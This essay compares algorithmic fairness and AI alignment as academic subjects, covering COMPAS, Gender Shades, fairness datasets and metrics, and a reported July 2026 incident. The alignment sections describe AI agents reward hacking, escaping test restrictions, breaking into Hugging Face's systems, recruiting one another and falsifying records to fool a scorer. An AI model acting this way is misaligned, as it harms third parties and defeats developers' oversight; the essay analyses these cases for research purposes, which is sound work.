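# How fairness and alignment differ as subjects for academic research

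## The argument from fairness to alignment

Algorithmic fairness is research on whether automated decisions treat groups of people unequally, and how to measure and reduce that inequality. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Both subjects began at the edge of computer science. Around 2010, researchers published a handful of fairness papers a year. By 2018 fairness had its own conference, and it now has a large literature in computer science and law. Some people who work on AI safety cite this growth as their reason for expecting universities to take up alignment in the same way.

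### One problem from each field

A bank trains a model on its records of past loans and uses it to decide new applications. As a precaution, it deletes the column for ethnicity. The model can still treat ethnic groups differently, because an applicant's postcode carries much of the same information. Redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, discriminated in the same way. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) formalised the problem. It showed how rules that look harmless relate to discriminatory ones when combined with background knowledge, such as who lives in which district, and tested the method on a dataset of German credit applicants.

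Unequal treatment can also arise without any prejudice in the records. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts college results from scores on the SAT, the US admissions test. Suppose students in the majority hire tutors, sit the test several times and report only their best score, while students in the minority do neither. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A single model that minimises total error will fit the majority, because there are more of them, and make more mistakes about the minority.

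An alignment problem can arise when a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests. Training strengthens any behaviour that earns the reward, including editing the tests instead of repairing the program. An engineer who reads a short change will notice this. But if the assistant writes more code than anyone can read, or is better than its reviewers at finding weaknesses in their checks, the company may see only that the tests pass. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, describes this class of failure as a system competently doing something its designers did not intend, which excludes a program that merely crashes.

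People use the word "alignment" more loosely than "fairness". In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch defines alignment as getting a system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants, and observes that most work on it concerns one person and one system. He classes fairness as a problem involving many people and one system. In *HCC Is All You Need*, Gilbert (2024) uses alignment as universities now commonly do, as an umbrella term for building systems that respect human intentions and values, and argues that it is just a type of human-centered computing, an existing academic field. If Gilbert is right, universities took up part of alignment long ago under another name. But he sets aside the strand that came from people worried about artificial general intelligence, and most of the doubt about academic interest concerns that strand.

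### A worked example

Most fairness research compares some rate across groups. For example, a hypothetical bank uses a model to flag loan applicants as likely to default. The bank would normally refuse those applicants and so never learn whether the model was right about them. For a trial, it lends to everyone and waits to see who defaults.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted | 40 | 24 |
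| Flagged, but repaid | 10 | 6 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, and repaid | 40 | 54 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 6/60 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/40 = 40% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model wrongly flags. Here, the model flagged 10 of the 50 people who repaid in group A and 6 of the 60 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the model fails to flag. It missed 10 of the 50 people who defaulted in group A and 16 of the 40 in group B.

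A reliable borrower in group A is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B, and a defaulter in group B is twice as likely to go unflagged as one in group A. The gap in selection rates is harder to judge, because more people in group A defaulted. Still, anyone with the eight counts can calculate the same rates. The *Snapshot* review says such measures are attractive because they need no assumptions about the data and outsiders can easily check them. But they protect only the average member of a group, so a model can have equal rates for both groups and still treat particular people badly.

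### How fairness became a field

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, dates the first wave of fairness research to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began to study discrimination in hiring and standardised tests. They developed many of the concepts that computer scientists use today, and *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces their quantitative definitions of fairness to the present. But they reached no general agreement on what fairness is, or on whether it can or should be quantified.

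Computer scientists began studying fairness around 2008, and the paper by Pedreschi and colleagues was among the first. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) addressed the weakness of group averages. It proposed, roughly, that a system should treat similar individuals similarly, with a separate measure of similarity for each task. But somebody has to supply that measure, and deciding which applicants count as similar is already a fairness problem. Few papers like these appeared at the time. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil left her job in 2011 to study such questions, and in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled that as far as she knew nobody else was thinking about them.

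Her post reported on the first workshop on the subject, held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 as part of the machine learning conference then called NIPS. Earlier that year, President Obama had called for a 90-day review of big data. The resulting report warned that data-driven decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. In the workshop's description, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas presented the event as a response to that call. A government had in effect set the field's research agenda before the field had a regular place to meet. Hardt and Barocas asked their colleagues which formal properties of fairness are meaningful, how a classifier can stay accurate without discriminating, and whether practical methods exist to test a classifier for compliance with a policy.

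In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that estimates for US judges whether a defendant will reoffend. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) calls this perhaps the most significant discovery of its kind. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) found a notable rise in papers on criminal risk assessment in the following years, and a similar rise in research on employment after a 2018 news story about a biased recruiting tool at Amazon. The whole field was growing at the time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the news caused these increases, but the same pattern in two separate subjects makes it more plausible.

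The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAT*, met at New York University's law school in February 2018. According to the organisers' announcement of FAT* (2018), the programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials, and they expected over 450 people, including policymakers and practitioners as well as academics. The *Snapshot* review, which grew out of a meeting of about 50 experts the following month, describes fairness as a niche topic that had become a major subfield, with an explosion of academic interest in the previous two years. It also describes the understanding of basic questions as still in its infancy.

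Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces alignment, by contrast, to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit outside any university. Over the next decade or so, a few established academics introduced the idea to machine learning researchers.

### Five meanings of academic uptake

People who say that academia took up fairness as a subject could mean any of five things.

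They may mean either the number of fairness papers or their share of the literature. Lenders and Oloo screened 6,027 search results and kept 1,570 papers on fairness from about fifteen years, which is a large number. The share can stay the same while the number grows, because the surrounding literature grows too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that fairness has stayed near 40% of papers on AI ethics, but that figure alone doesn't show whether researchers now write more fairness papers or fewer.

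A field can be large and still neglect much of its subject, including its central problems. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined 224 papers from the first four years of the FAT* conference, by then renamed FAccT, and found an outsized focus on quantitative work about fairness, at the expense of policy and governance. Lenders and Oloo found that the literature deals overwhelmingly with North America and Europe. The gap could be wider in alignment. *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI researcher's memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, describes the "AI Safety" that entered the mainstream as a sanitized version that left out the risk of human extinction.

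Whether a subject outlasts its first enthusiastic students depends on permanent posts and funding. In its first year, FAT* had money from the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research, among others. The early signs of support for alignment were much smaller. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, written by a PhD student, reports that one faculty member at the University of Amsterdam wanted to design a course and four more were starting to learn about the subject, and rightly calls this weak evidence.

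Last, the public presumably cares about the effect on deployed systems. Laufer and colleagues asked people connected with FAccT about the field's impact outside academia, and they generally believed it had been less than expected. Only 60 of the 918 people emailed replied, so the survey is better evidence of the mood among committed members than of what companies changed. But that mood is still informative, because committed members have good reason to judge their field's influence generously.

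### The precedent, step by step

In August 2019, Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, argued that researchers would respond to alignment problems as they had to unfairness in AI systems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave roughly 90% odds that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about it. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually, so failures would show up while they were still small and researchers would fix them. Other people expected researchers to patch only the symptoms and redeploy. Shah replied that someone had noticed AI systems were not particularly fair, and "now there's just a ton of research into fairness."

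That is one remark in a long interview, and he did not spell out the steps. Written out as an argument about universities, the fairness precedent goes like this:

1. Universities took up fairness quickly.
2. Certain conditions explain why they did: harms that people could see, public datasets, models small enough for a university to study, laws that already banned discrimination, and agreement that the problem was real.
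3. Alignment shares enough of these conditions.
4. So universities will take up alignment too.

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other. Here it counts against step 3, the claim that alignment shares enough of the conditions. Whether it matters depends on step 2, because the missing condition must have helped fairness. For example, the lack of an alignment counterpart to the Civil Rights Act would be serious if anti-discrimination law made fairness urgent and drew legal scholars to it, but would not matter if computer scientists would have written the same papers without any statute. Even a serious disanalogy only removes a reason for the forecast, since universities might still take up alignment for reasons that never applied to fairness.

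In the first wave of fairness research, by the 1970s, researchers had the law, plenty of visible discrimination and several numerical definitions, but they reached no lasting consensus, so these conditions were evidently not sufficient by themselves. The growth after 2014 must be partly due to something new, such as the spread of machine learning into consequential decisions. The first wave also suggests that "quickly" somewhat overstates the field's pace. Fairness got its own conference about ten years after the work of Pedreschi and colleagues, but more than fifty years after the Civil Rights Act.

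The argument also needs "take up" to mean the same thing in its premise about fairness and its conclusion about alignment. Researchers published a great many papers on fairness but, in the opinion of the fairness community itself, had less success with deployed systems, so the precedent gives no reason to expect more than that for alignment. This matters for Shah's version because he forecast that researchers would correct failures, not just publish about them. He granted that companies had kept deploying unfair systems in the meantime, and thought they were right to, since the benefits outweighed the unfairness. That reasoning applies to alignment only for failures that people can live with while they are being fixed, which is why he emphasized gradual development.

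The comparison with fairness may not hold equally for all parts of alignment. Critch scored several research areas out of ten for how neglected they were, and called the scores entirely subjective. Fairness fell from 7 in 2015 to 3 in 2020. Over the same period, preference learning, in which a system works out what people want from their behaviour, fell from 5 to 1. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, fell from 9 to 8, and he expected it to fall only to 7 by 2030. By these scores, preference learning had already become much less neglected, as fairness had, while agent foundations had barely changed.

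Shah said that historical case studies of how people dealt with new technologies could change his mind about whether AI researchers fix problems by default. His interviewers asked what would happen if nobody recognised an AI system's failures as failures in the first place. He replied that it would be strange never to catch a system deliberately hiding information before the stakes became extreme, but admitted that he had no particular argument why that could not happen.

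## Harms already seen and failures still feared

Shah's forecast relies on people noticing AI failures and agreeing that they are failures. Fairness researchers had relatively little trouble with this, because they could point to harm that had already occurred. A harm is observable, in the sense that matters here, if it passes three tests:

1. It has happened, and is not just a prediction.
2. Identifiable people suffered it. Nobody has to publish their names, but someone with the right records could pick them out.
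3. An outsider can show it without needing the cooperation of whoever built the system.

These tests are demanding, and even some famous fairness research doesn't pass all of them.

### The COMPAS investigation

In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores could be making the courts less fair, and called for the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so journalists at ProPublica carried out their own study. According to their article, *Machine Bias*, Northpointe, the company that sold the COMPAS risk scores, kept its calculations secret. It based the scores on 137 questions about each defendant, none of them about race.

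The journalists could test the scores without knowing the formula by comparing them with what defendants went on to do. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. In response to a public records request, the sheriff's office gave them scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, matched them to the scores by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

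To calculate error rates, they used 7,214 people with two full years of follow-up and counted a medium or high score as a flag. The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
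| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |

COMPAS would have wrongly flagged about 421 Black defendants instead of 805 if their false positive rate had matched that of white defendants. The county's records identify each of the 805. The table can't show how many of them stayed in jail because of their scores, since judges also had other information.

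Individual cases are the best evidence that COMPAS risk scores could affect how long a person spent in prison. Paul Zilly, a construction worker in Wisconsin, had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and his lawyer had agreed a plea deal with the prosecutor for a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, after the designer of COMPAS testified that he had not meant it for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months. The judge said he would probably have given 18 months in the first place without the score, which would mean it had added six months to the original sentence. The case is not evidence of racial bias.

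Northpointe disputed the analysis from the start. *Response to ProPublica*, from equivant, the firm that now sells COMPAS, reports that the company analysed ProPublica's data samples itself and "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued that the scores were about equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures partly support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged were arrested again. The two sides therefore disagreed largely about which rate to use when judging bias.

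Critics with no stake in COMPAS could also check ProPublica's work. Its files became a standard dataset for fairness research, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important data-processing error in the files on two-year recidivism. The error counts against ProPublica's figures, but the case still passes the third test, because the vendor and an independent researcher could each use the same records to try to prove the journalists wrong.

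### Faces and hospital patients

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The two existing test sets had too few darker-skinned people to compare skin types, since about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. So they built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose politicians because their identities are known and governments publish their photographs under permissive licences. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale.

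Buolamwini and Gebru tested companies' gender classification programs on photos of members of parliament. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women (about 94 of 271) and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men (about 3 of 385). These errors certainly happened, and the researchers showed them without any help from inside the companies. But it's hard to say that anyone suffered, since the members of parliament lost nothing when a program got their gender wrong in a test. Buolamwini and Gebru were worried that similar errors in face recognition could lead police to accuse the wrong person, but they did not report a case of this.

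The health-care study is closer to COMPAS. US health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients should get extra help with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of people. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

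The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. If two people are equally ill but one has cost less because of less access to doctors, the algorithm will give that person a lower score, and the extra help will go to the other. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A health system with the scores and medical records could have listed the patients who had missed out, though the researchers did not name them.

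Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that after outside researchers found the bias, the manufacturer confirmed it in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with them on a version that cut it by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84%. Most of the bias on that measure went away when the algorithm predicted something closer to illness.

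Fairness problems can be hard to demonstrate. Each of these studies needed data on people's race or skin type, which many organisations don't record. The famous cases are known partly because somebody had the records. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) points out that privacy standards discourage companies from collecting such data and that in some domains the law forbids it. Even a company that wants to check its own model may therefore be unable to.

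### How much the cases mattered for research

The main evidence that visible harms attract researchers is the rise in research on criminal risk assessment after the COMPAS story and on hiring after the Amazon story. Lenders and Oloo also found that the share of fairness papers concentrating on a particular domain, such as health, criminal justice or employment, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023.

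They did not count a paper that tested a general method on the COMPAS data as a paper about criminal justice unless its abstract described something more, such as consulting people who work in the courts. Under this strict rule, about 72% of papers in 2023 had no particular domain. Most fairness researchers were working on definitions and general methods rather than investigating a specific harm to specific people, and they could have done this work without knowing about the Broward County case.

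Pedreschi and colleagues published in 2008 and the first workshop met in 2014, both before any of these three studies, so visible harms can't explain why fairness research began. They more plausibly explain why it kept growing, because researchers who had to justify a general method could now cite a case that readers had seen in the news. If so, alignment would benefit from a few indisputable cases of harm, though it doesn't need a steady supply of them to become an academic subject.

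### Catastrophes, precursors and incidents

People who discuss alignment failures often confuse three things. A *feared catastrophe* is an outcome that has not happened, such as AI systems escaping human control and killing many people. A *precursor* is behaviour in an experiment or in training that would be a step towards such an outcome. An *incident* is a case in which a system's unintended behaviour affected somebody outside the experiment.

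Whether a behaviour counts as a precursor depends on the threat model, which is an account of what could go wrong, by what steps, and with what result. Cheating on a test is a precursor if the threat model involves systems that pursue a high score by any available means, but it is mostly irrelevant if the threat model is about criminals misusing AI.

For a long time, alignment researchers could point only to a feared catastrophe and some modest precursors. In the best-known precursor, an AI agent playing a boat-racing video game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Anyone could watch the recording, but nobody had been harmed, and a reviewer could reasonably blame a badly designed scoring rule. The catastrophe itself could not provide useful evidence, because by the time it happened it would be too late for research. A reviewer who called the subject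 speculative was therefore describing the evidence fairly accurately, even if that was a poor reason to reject a paper.

By the middle of 2026, the precursors were much more serious. The Decoder reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Anthropic had reported agents escaping from their test environments to cheat on tasks.

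OpenAI found similar behaviour when it reviewed its own training records. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software. The agent obtained the original instead, submitted a copy and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it asked whether this was allowed, then carried on. The coding assistant that edits its tests cheats in the same way, but with less skill. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run, and that training then reinforced it.

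### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following days, agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and was running with fewer safeguards than its public products.

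OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, although its designers didn't intend this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had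 got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

If alignment means getting systems to pursue what their developers intend, the break-in was both a security failure and an alignment failure. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack things, had reduced their safeguards, and had put them in a container that leaked. Better security would have prevented the break-in, but the security failure doesn't explain why the agents went looking for a way out. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and that over 90% of the 533 agents it tracked through this period quickly joined in anyway. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. That prompt would help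 outsiders judge how far the instructions contributed.

The incident also bears on Shah's unanswered question of whether people would catch a system hiding information before the stakes became extreme. In this case they did, though late. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The cases it found were all small in scale, and where agents gave a purpose in their reasoning, it was to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated cases. It also had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

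### From precursor to catastrophe

The incident makes the feared catastrophe more credible only with the help of further assumptions. Written out, the inference is:

1. Current models sometimes pursue success at a task by means that their developers would forbid.
2. Developers will not reliably remove this tendency from later models.
3. Later models will be more capable and will have access to more important systems.
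4. At some point, such a model will do something harmful that people don't notice, or can't stop, in time.
5. The harm will be catastrophic, and not merely expensive.

The evidence for the first premise is now very strong. The second is less certain. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed, but that excludes any it has not observed, and the July agents came from a training process in which cheating had been increasing. The third premise comes close to describing what AI companies are trying to do. OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

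For the fourth, the evidence from July is mixed. An OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise its significance. Forlini reports that the company learned of its agents' breach of Hugging Face about a week after it happened. But once staff understood what was happening, they began shutting down the evaluation.

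Even if each of the five premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 33% likely (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This is a fair reason not to treat the July incident as a small catastrophe that only needs scaling up. But it is a weak argument against doing the research, since a one in three chance of catastrophe would be intolerable. A sceptic has to argue that at least one premise is very unlikely.

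The agents that acted against Hugging Face in July were trying to pass a test. Nothing in the published reports suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone or had any use for power beyond the evaluation, and most of the activity died down when many agent runs ended. OpenAI had also created unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, weak safeguards and an enormous allowance of computation for each attempt. Engineers in other fields normally respond to an accident by fixing its cause, without concluding that the next one will kill everybody.

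The best reply is that a catastrophe doesn't require malice or grand ambitions. The agents' goal, a passing score, was harmless in itself, but in pursuing it they gained access to other people's systems, recruited one another and tried to cover their tracks. Those steps would be useful for almost any goal. OpenAI observed that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. A more capable system with an equally mundane goal might do the same things on a larger scale.

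This reply counters the idea that only a malicious system could be dangerous. It doesn't fully establish the fifth premise, because breaking into a company's servers is far from causing a catastrophe, and we learn little from the incident about what lies in between. METR's agreement with OpenAI explicitly excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. AI researchers still dispute whether the catastrophe is plausible at all.

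Fairness researchers have also argued from precursors. Buolamwini and Gebru argued from errors in a laboratory test to wrongful accusations they had not observed. Their argument took far fewer steps than the corresponding one in alignment, because police forces were already using face recognition, with at least 117 million Americans in their databases, and the harm of accusing the wrong person is familiar. A reader could accept the conclusion without believing anything unusual about the future. The alignment argument depends on claims about systems that don't exist yet, and the July incident has removed only a step or two from it.

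### Which tests alignment now passes

Alignment meets the first test because AI agents acted against their developer's intentions and did real damage to a third party, and no one involved disputes this.

On the second test, the clearest victim is a company, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, with no sign of tampering with the public models that users download. Staff had to rebuild the affected machines and worked around the clock to respond. When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intruders had reached any customer data. The company was harmed, but none of the published accounts identifies an individual who, like Zilly, lost money, health or liberty, so alignment passes the second test only if an organisation counts as a victim.

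In the third case, outsiders could show part of what happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. It did not know whose system it was, and supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Either would have pointed to an ordinary crime with AI as the tool. The incident was an alignment failure because the agents were acting against their developer's wishes, but nothing in Hugging Face's disclosure showed this.

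That information had to come from OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* dates OpenAI's announcement to five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were then demanding more details, while OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. METR's investigation was independent in that METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and reached its own conclusions. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

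ProPublica obtained the records under Florida law and needed nothing from Northpointe. Alignment therefore passes the third test for the damage but not for its cause, which outsiders could establish only with the developer's help. This dependence is probably a bigger obstacle for universities than the shortage of individual victims. *Gender Shades* had no individual victims either, and Fabris and colleagues still cite it among the important works in the field. Any laboratory with a set of photographs could repeat that kind of test, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat METR's investigation, and even METR could not run the model that led the attack.

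## Public datasets and agreed measures

Most fairness researchers never had to investigate a company. With a free dataset, an ordinary computer and a formula that reviewers already knew, they could write a paper in five steps:

1. Download a table in which each row describes a person and one column holds the outcome to predict, such as whether the person repaid a loan.
2. Choose a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to divide the people into groups.
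3. Choose a measure of how differently a model treats the groups.
4. Train a model and reduce the disparity, by altering the data beforehand, adding a constraint to the training, or correcting the model's decisions afterwards.
5. Plot accuracy against disparity, and compare the result with earlier methods on the same table.

The new idea normally comes in step 4, and the researcher can borrow the other steps. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), for example, studies how making a model forget some of its training data affects fairness. It uses three familiar datasets and takes its protected attributes from earlier papers.

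### Two measures on the bank's table

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model flags a person, Y = 1 that the person really has the predicted outcome, and A the person's group. *Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

*Equalized odds* requires equal shares among people with the same actual outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 0 and y = 1

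This compares false positive rates when y = 0 and true positive rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly flags) when y = 1.

The hypothetical bank's model fails both, because its selection rates and its error rates all differ between the groups.

The bank could crudely lower group A's selection rate to group B's by removing the flags from a random 20 of the 50 flagged applicants in group A. On average, 16 of those 20 would default and 4 would repay.

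| | Original model | After removing 20 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, both groups together | 158/200 = 79% | 146/200 = 73% |
| Selection rate, A and B | 50% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20% and 10% | 12% and 10% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80% and 60% | 48% and 60% |

The model now satisfies demographic parity, but its accuracy has fallen by six points. It still fails equalized odds, and the gap in true positive rates has changed direction. Because the groups default at different rates, no model better than guessing can satisfy both measures exactly. The two columns give two points on the plot in step 5. A method that reached a gap of zero with 76% accuracy would be an improvement, and probably publishable.

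### Three popular datasets

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, went through 558 fairness articles from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. They found 226 datasets. Only nine appeared in ten or more articles, and over 100 appeared just once. The three most popular were:

| Dataset | Articles | People | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
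| Adult | 118 | 48,842 respondents to a 1994 US government survey | Income above $50,000 |
| COMPAS | 81 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida | New arrest within two years |
| German Credit | 35 | Borrowers from a bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | Paying every instalment on time |

Anyone can download these tables, which include protected attributes that many organisations' own records lack. Outcomes also differ between the groups, so researchers have a disparity to reduce. According to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), Adult was first used in a fairness paper in 2009, partly because it included sensitive attributes. Later researchers had to use it to compare their results with earlier ones, and the main fairness software packages included it as a standard example. A familiar dataset also reassured reviewers that nobody had made up the data to suit the method. By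 2021, Adult had appeared in more than 300 fairness papers.

All three datasets have serious flaws. In one, the task is to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 in 1994, which hardly anyone needs to do, and the threshold distorts the results. $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a model can be accurate for these two groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone in them. Models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, but Ding and colleagues found that a standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women.

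"Retiring Adult" traced the Adult dataset back to the original survey, recovered the exact incomes, and varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more with a threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, than with one near $50,000. Hundreds of papers had measured the loss of accuracy at the dataset's standard $50,000 threshold, where it happened to be low.

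COMPAS has a more realistic task, but it contains the data-processing error that Barenstein found, and it records arrests instead of crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model with equal error rates in the data can still be unfair in practice. In German Credit, researchers can't tell men from women, because one code covers single men as well as women who are or have been married. Fabris and colleagues found papers that used sex as the protected attribute years after a corrected description of the data had come out.

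### The abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that better data would not be enough, because the recipe removes a model from the setting that makes its decisions fair or unfair. They described five "traps":

- **Framing:** the researcher studies too small a part of the system. A risk score may treat races equally, but a judge who follows it for some defendants and overrules it for others can still treat them unequally.
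- **Portability:** the researcher moves a method from one setting to another, such as from courts to hiring, where its assumptions no longer hold.
- **Formalism:** the researcher replaces a disputed concept with a formula. US discrimination law asks whether an employer had a good reason for a test and refused a less discriminatory alternative, but a formula taken from regulators' four-fifths rule only compares selection rates.
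- **Ripple effect:** the researcher overlooks how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- **Solutionism:** the researcher assumes that the best remedy is a technical one.

This criticism came from inside the field. Selbst and colleagues presented it at the FAT* conference, and two of the five had helped write the paper that turned the four-fifths rule into a formula. The five considered most fairness papers excellent on their own terms, but wanted researchers to include judges, employers and institutions in what they modelled.

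Researchers responded mostly by improving the data. Ding and colleagues released replacements for Adult from a much larger US survey, with five prediction tasks covering every state from 2014 to 2018. The income task alone covers 1.66 million people in 2018. They found that the effect of a fairness correction varied greatly from state to state, which supports the warning about portability. Fabris and colleagues documented more than 200 alternatives to the three popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, acknowledges the problems with these three but still uses them alongside the new data because they are a de facto benchmark.

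Fairness researchers needed data that were convenient and familiar, and they could publish a great deal before anyone established that the data were good. Convenient, familiar data would also be enough for alignment if academic uptake means papers, but flaws in the data matter much more if it means an effect on deployed systems.

### What alignment has instead

Alignment has many public tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, though its broad definition of safety also includes bias. Refusal tests give a model harmful requests and score how far it complies. TruthfulQA, a common test of honesty, has 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Sycophancy tests check whether a model gives the answer the user seems to want.

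With public datasets and agreed measures, a university group can study alignment in nearly the same way as fairness. It downloads an open-weight model and a set of prompts, picks an automatic scorer, adjusts the model, and plots the failure rate against some measure of usefulness. Refusal has a natural trade-off to plot. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

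Where such tests exist, the work is now routine enough for AI systems to do much of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Alignment research may therefore soon need academics least in the area where it most resembles fairness research.

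### Safetywashing

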